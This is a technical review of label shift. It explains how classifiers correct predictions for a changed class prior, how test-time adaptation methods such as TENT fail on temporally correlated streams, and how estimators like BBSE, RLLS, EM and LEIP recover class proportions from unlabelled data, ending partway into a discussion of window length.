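# Estimating the class prior of an unlabelled test stream for self-training under label shift

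## Label shift, unlabelled streams and self-training

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The class prior is the proportion of inputs that belong to each class, for example one fox for every nine deer. Once the classifier is in use, the prior usually differs from the one in its training data, and it often keeps changing. The classifier's predictions depend on the prior it learned, so it makes systematic errors when the prior changes. This is worse for a model that keeps learning from its own predictions during use, because it then trains on its errors.

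A camera trap is a simple case. It stands in one place and photographs whatever animal sets it off, and a classifier names the species. Seasons and migration change which animals pass. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras and divided each camera's record into intervals of 30 days, or longer where images were scarce. At an average camera, the two most common classes make up about 71% of the images. To measure how fast the mix changes, they sum the absolute changes in each species' share from one interval to the next, then average these sums over the camera's record. The sum ranges from 0 for two intervals with the same mix to 2 for two with no species in common. One camera scores 0.77, so on average about 39% of the mix moved from one species to another between neighbouring intervals.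 Another scores 0.12, or about 6%.

Jeon and colleagues train their models on labels from past intervals, but in many deployments labels arrive long after the predictions are due, or never. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a clinic in that position. In August it trains a pneumonia detector on a year of chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of the week's patients. The model is the same as in August, so the patients must have changed, but the true rate of pneumonia need not be 5%. It may well be higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy.

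### What changes and what stays fixed

We can't estimate the class prior from the unlabelled X-rays without assuming something about what January has in common with August. Each of the usual assumptions holds one part of the data distribution fixed. Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its class, $p$ denotes probabilities in the training data and $q$ denotes probabilities during use.

Under label shift, the class prior changes, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $q(x|y) = p(x|y)$. For example, pneumonia is more common in January, but X-rays of pneumonia patients look the same as before, as do those of healthy patients. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, while the probability of each class given the input stays the same, $q(y|x) = p(y|x)$. A clinic that starts to admit older patients will take different X-rays,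 but any given X-ray should still get the same diagnosis. Under concept drift, the correct label for a given input changes. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, call this concept shift and define it by a fixed $p(x)$ and a changed $p(y|x)$, as when annotators adopt a different method. When $p(x)$ is fixed, this shift can't be detected from unlabelled data, because the distribution of inputs is the same as before.

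Label shift and covariate shift call for different responses to the same evidence. Lipton and colleagues consider a model whose only feature is whether the patient coughs. A cough is ordinarily weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic it may be much stronger evidence, but a model that assumes covariate shift will still treat it as weak. The direction of causation can help indicate which assumption fits. Diseases cause symptoms and animals cause photographs, so it is natural to suppose that the frequency of the cause can change while its effects stay the same. This is only a rough guide, because snow and undergrowth also affect the photograph.

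A change in class proportions does not establish label shift, because covariate shift can also change them. If the test stream contains more older patients, and older patients have more pneumonia, the overall rate rises but $p(y|x)$ stays the same, so a model with correct probabilities needs no correction.

In work on test-time adaptation, which uses only unlabelled inputs to update a model or its predictions during use, "covariate shift" mostly means a change in how inputs look. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists image corruptions and changes in sensor or style under the term, and describes covariate shift as the most widely studied setting in the field. It adds that real shifts often combine covariate shift with label shift.

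### Lasting changes and runs

The clinic's prior changes and then holds for weeks, so the order of the January patients hardly matters. In other streams the prior changes from one stretch to the next, and the order matters a great deal. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which other cars dominate the view on the highway while pedestrians and bicycles appear downtown. In data from body-worn sensors, a fall lasts a moment and sleep lasts for hours. *NOTE* calls such streams temporally correlated. Their classes arrive in runs, so the prior of a short window differs from the prior of the whole stream.

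Suppose deer make up 20% of a camera's images in a month, and one afternoon a herd sets the camera off sixty times. A window of 64 images from that afternoon is nearly all deer, although the monthly prior has not changed. The window's prior is the useful one for identifying the animal in a blurred picture from that afternoon. But updating a model's parameters on the window is risky, because the updated parameters remain after the herd leaves.

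Short windows bring two further difficulties. First, their class counts vary by chance. With ten equally common classes in random order, a batch of 64 images contains 6.4 of each class on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Second, a run of sixty pictures of one herd of deer in the same light is not a set of independent samples of deer, so the assumption that each class keeps its distribution of inputs holds at best loosely within that run.

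### Correcting a prediction for a new prior

When label shift does hold and the new prior is known, a short formula repairs the predictions and leaves the model alone. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, derive it from Bayes' rule. For the training data the rule gives

$$p(x|y) = \frac{p(y|x)\,p(x)}{p(y)},$$

and the same equation holds during use with $q$ in place of $p$. Label shift makes the left-hand sides equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the new posterior, the probability of a class given the input, yields

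$$q(y|x) = p(y|x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is prior correction: the new posterior is proportional to the old posterior times the new prior over the old prior. With the sum written out, as in *Shift Happens* (2021), it reads

$$q(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)\,q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'|x)\,q(y')/p(y')}.$$

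A model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients gives a new patient a probability of 0.7 of being sick, but only 10% of patients in the clinic are sick. Multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its share in the clinic to its share in training gives scores of 0.7 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.14 for "sick" and 0.3 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.54 for "healthy". Dividing 0.14 by the sum of the scores, 0.68, gives a corrected probability of about 0.21, so the patient is probably healthy. At this prevalence, the model's original output would have to exceed 0.9 for "sick" to be the more likely diagnosis.

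The result is sensitive to the formula's inputs. If the clinic believed that 30% of its patients were sick, the same output of 0.7 would be corrected to exactly 0.5. The formula also assumes that the model's outputs are accurate probabilities, but Sipka and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be over-confident. If only 60% of training-type patients with an output of 0.7 were really sick, the correct figure at 10% prevalence would be 0.14, not 0.21. The formula cannot correct for a class that was absent from the training data, because its old prior is zero. The largest practical obstacle is that the new prior is unknown and has to be estimated from the unlabelled stream.

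### Learning from the model's own predictions

Prior correction cannot help a model recognise blurred or noisy images. For that, most test-time adaptation methods change the model itself. Because the test stream has no labels, they use the model's own predictions to guide the changes, which is called self-training. Self-training starts from the source model, which is the classifier before any adaptation.

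The simplest version of self-training uses pseudo-labels. The model predicts a class for an unlabelled input, then trains on that prediction as if it were the true label. A hard pseudo-label names one class, and a soft one spreads probability over several. As Liang, He and Tan (2023) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, the technique comes from semi-supervised learning, which combines a loss on unlabelled data with a loss on labelled data. Test-time adaptation usually lacks the labelled part, so there is no outside check on wrong pseudo-labels. Methods therefore try to clean the pseudo-labels or give doubtful ones less weight.

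Training a model on its own unchanged soft predictions gives a zero gradient under the usual cross-entropy loss with the target held fixed, because the target and prediction are already equal. One way to get a different target is to use two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The student is trained on the teacher's predictions as pseudo-labels, while the teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. CoTTA, a well-known method of this type, also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of each image and occasionally resets some randomly chosen parameters to their original values to limit drift.

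Entropy minimisation does without explicit labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a model by making its predictions more confident. Their measure of doubt is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y|x)\,\log p(y|x),$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The case for it is empirical: on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right. For a single input the objective has a trivial solution, which is to give everything to the class already in front. TENT, as the method is known, optimises a whole batch at once over shared parameters, and it changes less than 1% of the model's parameters. Sharing makes the trivial solution harder to reach but does not remove it, since a model that confidently assigns every input to one class also has zero entropy. Niu and colleagues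 warn that entropy objectives can collapse in this way when the class distribution shifts.

For the patient in the previous example, raising the output from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers its entropy from 0.61 to 0.33 (in natural logarithms). Entropy minimisation on that patient alone therefore pushes the output upwards, even though the correct output at 10% prevalence is 0.21.

The parameters that TENT changes sit in the network's batch normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each feature $f$, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

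$$\text{BN}(f) = \gamma\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ordinarily $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. TENT and several related methods compute them afresh from each test batch, which cancels much of the effect of fog or noise. TENT then takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ after it has made its predictions, so the step affects only the batches that follow.

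Normalisation statistics computed from the test batch are safe only if the batch holds a fair mixture of classes. If a feature averages 2 for vehicles and 0 for animals, an even batch has a mean of 1, and subtracting it puts vehicles at +1 and animals at −1. A batch of vehicles alone has a mean of 2, so vehicles land at 0 and the feature no longer identifies them as vehicles. More generally, Gong and colleagues point out that under temporal correlation the batch mean contains information about the class, which normalisation subtracts.

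### Corrupted images and uneven streams

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from three benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of small photographs and CIFAR-100 has 100, and each dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made corrupted versions, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to the test or validation images at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in contrast and JPEG compression. Researchers usually train on the clean images and test at the highest severity.

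On CIFAR-10-C in shuffled order, Wang and colleagues found an error of 40.8% for the source model and 14.3% for TENT. Updating the normalisation statistics alone reduced the error to 17.3%, so the learning step contributed only three points of the reduction.

These test sets contain every class equally often, so a method that assumes a uniform class prior is right by construction. To study label shift or temporal correlation, researchers first have to make the stream uneven, which they commonly do in one of two ways.

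One way to build a label-shifted stream is to oversample chosen classes. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2023) do this in *ODS*, a method that tracks the class prior while the model adapts. They make one or several classes appear 2, 5 or 10 times as often as each other class. With ten classes and one oversampled, that class makes up 18%, 36% or 53% of the stream. If the stream is in random order, the shift in the prior lasts throughout, and examples of the same class are not grouped together.

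The other way keeps the images and changes their order. Gong and colleagues order CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C using a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Lowering its concentration parameter makes classes cluster more strongly in time. ImageNet-C has too few images per class for this, so they sort it by class. The prior of a single batch can be extreme even though the prior of the whole stream stays uniform.

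Changing only the order of the test stream reversed the benefit of adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model's error was 42.3% in either order, while TENT's was 18.8% on the uniform stream and 76.4% on the correlated one. Updating the normalisation statistics without any learning gave 21.6% and 73.4%, so nearly all of the damage came from the statistics. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100-C, where TENT only lost its advantage, with an error of 66.9% against 66.6% for the source model.

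The same thing happens in streams in their original order, though not always as badly. On KITTI driving footage with synthetic rain, the source model's error was 12.3% and TENT's was 39.6%. On recordings of human activity from body-worn sensors, the errors were 62.6% and 64.1%.

A method that pushes its predictions towards equal class proportions has the right target for a reordered stream taken as a whole but not for an oversampled one, so results on one kind of uneven stream do not carry over to the other. In both, the model learned from clean images and has to classify corrupted ones, so strict label shift does not hold. Zhou and colleagues instead assume generalised label shift, in which the prior and the inputs both change but each class keeps its distribution in some representation.

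## Estimating class proportions from one unlabelled batch

The simplest way to estimate the class prior of a batch is to run the classifier and count the share of images it assigns to each class. This estimate has a bias that does not shrink as the batch grows. Suppose a classifier separates two classes, A and B, and correctly labels 90% of A images and 80% of B images (its recalls). It labels the other 20% of B images as A. If A makes up 20% of a large batch, the estimated share of A is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34, or 34% instead of the true 20%.

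The bias depends on the true prior. The classifier labels 20% of images as A when the batch contains none, and 90% when every image is A. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when two-thirds of the batch is A. Counting also understates change, because a rise of 10 points in the true share of A raises the predicted share by only 7 points.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

The bias is predictable, so we can undo it. Under label shift, the images within each class look as they did in training, so a fixed classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before. Write $\hat y$ for the predicted class. Lipton and colleagues combine this fact with the law of total probability:

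$$q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\, q(y = j).$$

The left-hand side is the share of predictions for class $i$, which we can count in the batch. The probabilities $p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)$ form the confusion matrix $C$, which we can measure on labelled data held out from training. Only the prior $q(y)$ is unknown. With the prediction shares in a vector $s$ and the prior in a vector $q$, the equation reads $s = Cq$, and the estimate is

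$$\hat q = \hat C^{-1}\hat s.$$

Lipton and colleagues call this Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) because it uses only the classifier's outputs. They note that epidemiologists published a forerunner in 1966, in work comparing a screening test with a reference test.

With two classes, the inversion is a subtraction and a division. The share of A predictions is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the true share of A, so if 34% of predictions are A, the estimated true share is (0.34 − 0.2)/0.7 = 20%.

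The estimator depends on three conditions. Label shift must hold, since otherwise the confusion matrix measured on held-out data doesn't describe the classifier's mistakes on the batch. Every class in the batch must have occurred in training. The confusion matrix must also be invertible, which it isn't if the classifier can't distinguish two classes or never predicts one of them. The classifier can easily fail to predict a rare class, because that class may never have the highest probability for any image. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes, which often gives an invertible "soft" confusion matrix. They also suggest merging the classes that the classifier confuses, although their separate shares then remain unknown.

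The classifier need not be accurate or calibrated. But a poor one makes the estimate very noisy, as the next calculation shows.

### Noise in small batches

Suppose the batch from the example holds 100 independent images. The share of A predictions then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.66/100}$, or 4.7 points. Dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of about 7 points for the estimated prior of 20%. If the recalls were 0.6 and 0.5, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 50 points, so the estimate would be useless even though the matrix would still be invertible.

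Noise can also push the estimate outside the possible range. If only 15% of the predictions are A, the formula gives (0.15 − 0.2)/0.7, or about −7%. In a batch of 100 images with no A at all, the share of A predictions falls to 15% or lower about one time in eight. It falls below 20%, which makes the estimate negative, nearly half the time. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero.

The confusion matrix also adds error. With 100 held-out images of B, the measured recall of B has a standard error of 4 points. If that recall is measured as 0.84 instead of 0.80, the estimate for the same batch is (0.34 − 0.16)/0.74, or 24%. More unlabelled images will not remove this error, because it comes from the labelled set.

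Lipton and colleagues bound both errors at once. They estimate the weight of each class, $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$, which is the factor that prior correction uses. With $n$ held-out labelled examples, $m$ unlabelled ones and $k$ classes, they show that with high probability

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

provided $n$ is large enough. Here $c$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being non-invertible. Their matrix holds joint frequencies of predicted and true class, so a class that was rare in training also makes $\sigma_{\min}$ small. The term $\|w\|^2$ grows with the shift. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend equal class proportions in the training set when nothing is known about the proportions to come.

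Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point out that plain inversion can go arbitrarily wrong on small samples, because the estimated matrix may be almost singular even when the true one is not. Their method, RLLS, estimates the amount of shift, $\theta = w - 1$, which is zero for every class when nothing has changed. Let $J$ be the matrix of joint frequencies and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones, so that $J\mathbf 1$ contains the prediction shares on training-type data. RLLS chooses

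$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \|\hat J\theta - (\hat s - \hat J\mathbf 1)\|_2 + \Delta\|\theta\|_2.$$

The first term asks the shift to explain the change in prediction shares. The second penalises large shifts, with a strength $\Delta$ that reflects the uncertainty in the matrix. A second step shrinks the result further:

$$\hat w = \mathbf 1 + \lambda\hat\theta, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

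If the two classes were equally common in training, a prior of 20% A means weights of 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 moves them to 0.7 and 1.3, which correspond to a prior of 35% A. Shrinkage makes the estimate less noisy but biases it towards the training prior, so it helps only while the noise it removes is larger than the bias it adds.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested this trade-off on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They drew 1,000 training examples in which five of the ten digits were rare (1% each), estimated weights for a balanced target set, and retrained the classifier with those weights. With only a handful of unlabelled images, ignoring the estimate gave the best accuracy. An intermediate $\lambda$ was best between 10 and 500 images, and using the estimate in full was best above 1,000. These boundaries depend on the classifier and the shift, but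 a typical test-time batch of 64 images is well inside the range where an intermediate $\lambda$ was best.

### Expectation-maximisation

Counting predictions discards the classifier's confidence. An image with a probability of 0.99 for A and one with 0.51 both count as one A. In 2002 Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker proposed an algorithm that uses the probabilities themselves. It alternates between adjusting the probabilities to match the current estimate of the prior and re-estimating the prior from the adjusted probabilities.

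Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out its two steps. The algorithm starts from the training prior, $q^{(0)}(y) = p(y)$. In round $t$, the expectation step applies prior correction to each of the $N$ images in the batch:

$$q^{(t)}(y=i \mid x_k) = \frac{p(y=i \mid x_k)\, q^{(t)}(y=i)/p(y=i)}{\sum_j p(y=j \mid x_k)\, q^{(t)}(y=j)/p(y=j)}.$$

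The maximisation step averages the corrected probabilities:

$$q^{(t+1)}(y=i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} q^{(t)}(y=i \mid x_k).$$

To apply the algorithm to the two-class example, suppose the classes were equally common in training and the classifier has only two outputs. Among images drawn from the training distribution that it labels A, a fraction 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 are A, so it outputs 0.82 for those. For images that it labels B, the probability of A is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11. The batch contains 34 images with the output 0.82 and 66 with the output 0.11.

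In the first round the prior is still 50%, so the correction changes nothing and the average is 0.34 × 0.82 + 0.66 × 0.11, or about 35%. In the second round, the ratios of new prior to old are 0.35/0.5 = 0.70 for A and 0.65/0.5 = 1.30 for B. Applying these ratios lowers the two probabilities of A from 0.82 to 0.71 and from 0.11 to 0.06, and the new average is 28%. Two further rounds give 25% and 23%, and the estimates settle at 20%.

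The algorithm maximises the likelihood of the batch, which means it looks for the prior under which the observed inputs would have been most probable. Apart from a constant, the quantity it maximises is

$$\sum_k \log \sum_i \frac{p(y=i \mid x_k)}{p(y=i)}\, q(y=i).$$

Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of the prior, so the sum is concave, as Alexandari and colleagues prove. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum. Its estimates also stay between 0 and 1. In the batch with 15% A predictions, where inversion gave −7%, EM converges to zero.

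EM works without retraining or a confusion matrix, but it needs calibrated probabilities. It also needs the training prior, which someone who downloads a ready-made model may not have.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Matrix inversion uses the classifier's error rates measured on labelled data, whereas EM infers how often the classifier is wrong from its predicted probabilities. If those probabilities are over-confident, EM underestimates the number of mistakes and corrects the estimated class proportions too little.

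Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, work this out for two classes that are equally common in training. The inputs of each class follow a bell curve, and the classifier labels an input by which side of the midpoint it falls on. It is right with probability $r$ in both classes, but reports the same confidence $c$ every time. If the new share of one class is $\alpha$, then even with unlimited data the estimated share is wrong by

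$$\left|\frac{(1-2\alpha)(r-c)}{1-2c}\right|.$$

(Garg and colleagues give the summed error in the weights of both classes, which is four times as large.) With a true accuracy of 84%, a reported confidence of 95% and a true share of 20%, EM converges to 27%. The error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the shift. In this symmetric example, it is zero when the classes stay equally common, so a test on unshifted data would not reveal it.

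Garg and colleagues prove that EM converges to the true prior if the classifier's soft confusion matrix is invertible and its whole list of class probabilities is calibrated. This means that among all inputs that receive the same list, each class occurs with the probability listed for it. It is not enough for the top prediction's confidence to match how often it is right.

The usual repair for over-confident networks is temperature scaling. A network computes a score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T$, fitted on held-out labelled data, which makes all predictions more or less confident together. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often leaves a systematic bias, in that the average predicted probability of a class differs from its actual frequency. Their bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a separate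 constant $b_i$ for each class:

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}.$$

Vector scaling, an existing method, also has the class constants $b_i$ but replaces the single $1/T$ with a multiplier for each class. The constants matter because minimising the usual log loss over $b_i$ forces the average predicted probability of class $i$ on the held-out set to equal its frequency there.

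A leftover bias does the most harm through the training prior in EM's formula. Suppose a model's probabilities for A average 0.6 on held-out data, but only half of that data is A. If we set the training prior to 0.5, the first round of EM returns 0.6 even on a batch with no shift, so the algorithm wrongly detects one. Alexandari and colleagues therefore set the training prior to the average prediction on held-out data instead of the frequency of the labels. They prove that, given enough data, EM then leaves the prior unchanged when there is no shift.

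The choice of training prior made a large difference on retinal photographs that a model graded for diabetic eye disease. Healthy eyes made up 73% of the original data and 50% after the shift. With temperature scaling and 500 images, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 points when the training prior came from average predictions, but lowered accuracy by 64.5 points when the prior came from the labels. With bias-corrected scaling, both choices raised accuracy by 3.8 points, as expected, because the two priors are then the same.

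### What the two estimators have in common

Matrix inversion and EM look like different methods, but Garg and colleagues show that both do the same thing at different resolutions. Take any summary $z$ of an input. Under label shift, the distribution of $z$ within each class stays fixed, so its distribution in the batch must be a mixture of the class distributions, weighted by the new prior:

$$q(z) = \sum_y p(z, y)\, w(y).$$

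An estimator chooses weights to make the two sides match. In BBSE, $z$ is the predicted class, and a set of linear equations expresses the match. In EM with a calibrated classifier, $z$ is the full list of predicted probabilities, and maximising the likelihood makes the two sides as close as possible.

In the worked example above, EM and the inversion both gave 20%. The classifier had one output for every image it labelled A and another for every image it labelled B, so its outputs contained no more information than its labels. Garg and colleagues ran this version of EM, with probabilities taken from the confusion matrix, on simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it performed about as well as BBSE. EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. Its advantage therefore comes from the finer probabilities, not from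 the use of likelihood.

For two bell curves whose centres lie two standard deviations apart, with 100 inputs and a true share of 20%, the calculated standard error is 6.7 points for an estimate from the predicted labels and about 5.7 points for one from exact probabilities. In this case, using the confidence scores reduces the standard error as much as adding about 37% more data would.

Garg and colleagues also split EM's error into a part from the finite batch, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, and a part from miscalibration, which doesn't depend on batch size. Finer-grained probabilities reduce the first part but are harder to calibrate from a small held-out set, which increases the second.

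### The older ranking and a recent challenger

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM, BBSE and RLLS on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the retina photographs. For CIFAR-10 they trained ten models and ran ten trials with each. In every trial they drew class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution and sampled test images to match. A concentration of 0.1 produces severe shift, with a few classes usually making up nearly the whole test set. The confusion-matrix methods tended to do best with uncalibrated probabilities, and EM after bias-corrected calibration. The main exception was CIFAR-100 under mild shift, where RLLS stayed slightly ahead with the largest samples.

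Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method called LEIP that they report as better than EM. It builds up the prior from the easiest images to the hardest:

1. Rank the images by the probability of their top class and set aside the most confident ones. The fraction to set aside is the lowest recall of any class on held-out data, so a lowest recall of 0.8 means the top 80%.
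2. Count the predicted classes of these images to get a first estimate of the prior.
3. Go through the remaining images in order of falling confidence. Correct each one for the current prior, take its most probable class, add that class to the count and update the prior.
4. Correct all the images for the final prior and count their most probable classes once more.

The reasoning is that confident predictions are rarely wrong, so they are a sound starting point for the doubtful ones. LEIP uses only the top class of each corrected prediction, while EM averages the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that LEIP can therefore tolerate less exact calibration than EM.

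Zhang and colleagues trained one network for CIFAR-10 and a smaller one for MNIST, and drew 50 sets of class proportions at each level of shift. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of Alexandari and colleagues, giving the mean squared error of the class weights in thousandths. Both sets of results use a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1 and 4,000 held-out images.

| Study | Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
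|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandari and colleagues (medians) | BBSE, soft | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| | RLLS, soft | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| | EM | 7.63 | 7.05 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Zhang and colleagues (means) | Counting predictions | 49.6 | – | – | – |
| | RLLS | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| | EM | 10.4 | 6.04 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| | LEIP | 9.41 | 5.39 | 2.39 | 0.96 |

The studies agree that EM is a poor choice under severe shift without bias-corrected calibration, but they disagree about how much this calibration helps. In the older study, bias-corrected temperature scaling reduced EM's error to less than a third of RLLS's. In the newer one, EM only matched RLLS with temperature scaling and needed vector scaling to clearly outperform it. The studies used different networks, and only Alexandari and colleagues sampled test images with replacement. A mean is also more sensitive to a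 few bad runs than a median. Any of these could explain the difference.

LEIP's lead over EM is small under severe shift and larger under mild shift. At a concentration of 10, with 2,500 held-out images and bias-corrected temperature scaling, its error was 0.33 against 1.15 for EM. On MNIST with plain temperature scaling, however, EM usually had the lower error.

LEIP's last step counts most probable classes, which can bring back some of the bias of counting. In the two-class example, even if LEIP corrected the probabilities with the true prior of 20%, an image labelled A would still have a probability of 0.53 of being A. It would keep its label, and the final count would again be 34%. LEIP also assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most images, and its good results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST come from such classifiers. Lipton and colleagues prove that the BBSE estimate converges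 to the true prior, and Garg and colleagues prove this for EM, but Zhang and colleagues do not prove it for LEIP. Until someone tests LEIP on harder data, EM with bias-corrected calibration seems the safer default.

The newer results from Zhang and colleagues also cast doubt on the advice about the training prior. They obtained lower errors for uncalibrated and temperature-scaled EM when they used label frequencies instead of average predictions. With temperature scaling and 2,500 held-out images, the error under severe shift fell from 9.53 to 2.47, well below the 5.03 of RLLS. These findings may not conflict with the apparently opposite result on the retina photographs, because Zhang and colleagues describe the choice as one of how to turn the estimated prior into weights at the end, whereas Alexandari and colleagues changed the prior inside the algorithm. The choice matters little when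 calibration includes class constants.

Differences in these errors also matter less than they may seem to. With CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes, an error of 0.1 in a weight changes a class's share by one percentage point. In the newer study, counting predictions was therefore off by about 2.2 points per class, and LEIP with bias-corrected temperature scaling by about 0.5. In the older study, the same calibration reduced EM's squared error by a factor of 22, but the gain in accuracy from correcting the predictions rose only from 5.2 to 5.8 points. Zhang and colleagues saw no significant gain in accuracy under milder shift and only a slight one under severe shift. In the severe case, average recall over the classes fell by a wide margin, because the correction moved doubtful images from rare classes to common ones.

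### How uncertain is one estimate?

All of these comparisons use thousands of test images. A test-time batch is much smaller, so chance affects the estimate more than the choice between good estimators does. Even with a perfect classifier, class counts would vary noticeably between batches of 64.

Whether this variation counts as an error depends on which share we want to estimate. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, distinguish a class's share of the sample from its share of the population the sample was drawn from. In the two-class example with 100 images, the standard error of 7 points applies to the population share. If exactly 20 of the 100 images are A and we want to recover that number, only the classifier's mistakes add noise, and the standard error is 5.5 points. We need the batch's share to correct the predictions in this batch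 and the population's share to predict the next batch.

Igiraneza and colleagues study how to put an interval around the estimated prior when there are two classes. They compare a general approach, the bootstrap, with their own Bayesian method, Precise Quantifier. The bootstrap draws new held-out and test sets at random from the existing ones, with replacement, estimates the prior from each pair, and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the estimates. Precise Quantifier sorts the classifier's scores into eight bins that hold equal numbers of held-out examples, then jointly estimates how each class spreads over the bins and what mixture of the two classes would produce the bin counts in the test set. Its interval therefore includes the uncertainty from both the labelled and the unlabelled data.

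They judged each method by the width of its 90% intervals, by how often the intervals contained the true share (the coverage), and by the error of its single best estimate. For most of the datasets they used 1,010 test sets, ten at each whole percentage from 0 to 100. In simulations with 1,000 held-out and 1,000 test examples, Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest intervals with sufficient coverage, and EM with vector scaling and the bootstrap came second, provided the classifier scored a random positive example above a random negative one at least 86% of the time. Precise Quantifier lost its advantage when the held-out set was less than about half the size of the test set.

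In the simulations, EM and the Bayesian method had similar errors. On real data, which included product and film reviews and HIV sequences, EM's point estimate was often slightly closer to the truth, but its intervals were usually wider. A third method had the lowest error on one set of reviews. EM thus keeps much of the reputation it had in the older studies, but a user who needs to know how far to trust an estimate may prefer the Bayesian method.

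Igiraneza and colleagues also tested what happens when a classifier's scores drift towards one class but the ranking of the examples stays the same. Precise Quantifier was unaffected because its bins depend only on the ranking. The confusion-matrix estimator kept its coverage, consistent with the claim that it works with uncalibrated classifiers, but under extreme drift its intervals became much wider and its errors much larger. This is probably because the classifier then puts almost every example in the same class, which makes the matrix close to non-invertible.

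Precise Quantifier does not yet extend to more than two classes. Treating each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative does not solve the problem, because the negative group is a mixture of classes. When the proportions within that group change, its input distribution changes too, and the label shift assumption no longer holds for the two groups.

Both kinds of interval also rely on the images being independent, so they will be too narrow for a run of similar pictures, such as those of the deer herd, because the classifier tends to repeat the same mistake on them.

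## Tracking class proportions as the stream changes

A batch of 64 images gives a rough estimate of the class prior, and averaging over more of the stream gives a steadier one. But if the prior is changing, the older images come from a different mix of classes, so a long average lags behind the current prior.

### How long should the window be?

Suppose a class makes up 10% of the stream now, and its share has been falling by 0.05 percentage points with every image. To leave classifier errors aside, suppose also that we see the true labels. We estimate the share by averaging over the last $n$ images. Chance contributes a squared error of $0.1 \times 0.9/n$. The images in the window are on average about $n/2$ images old, so the estimate is also too high by $n \times 0.0005/2$. Together,

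$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{0.09}{n} + \left(\frac{0.0005\,n}{2}\right)^2.$$

The best window is about 90 images long. Its noise is 3.2 points and its lag is 2.2 points, for a typical error of 3.9 points. With 10 images, the noise alone is 9.5 points, and with 500 images, the lag alone is 12.5 points.

For a drift of $\delta$ per image and a variance $v$ for a single observation, the best window and its root-mean-square error are

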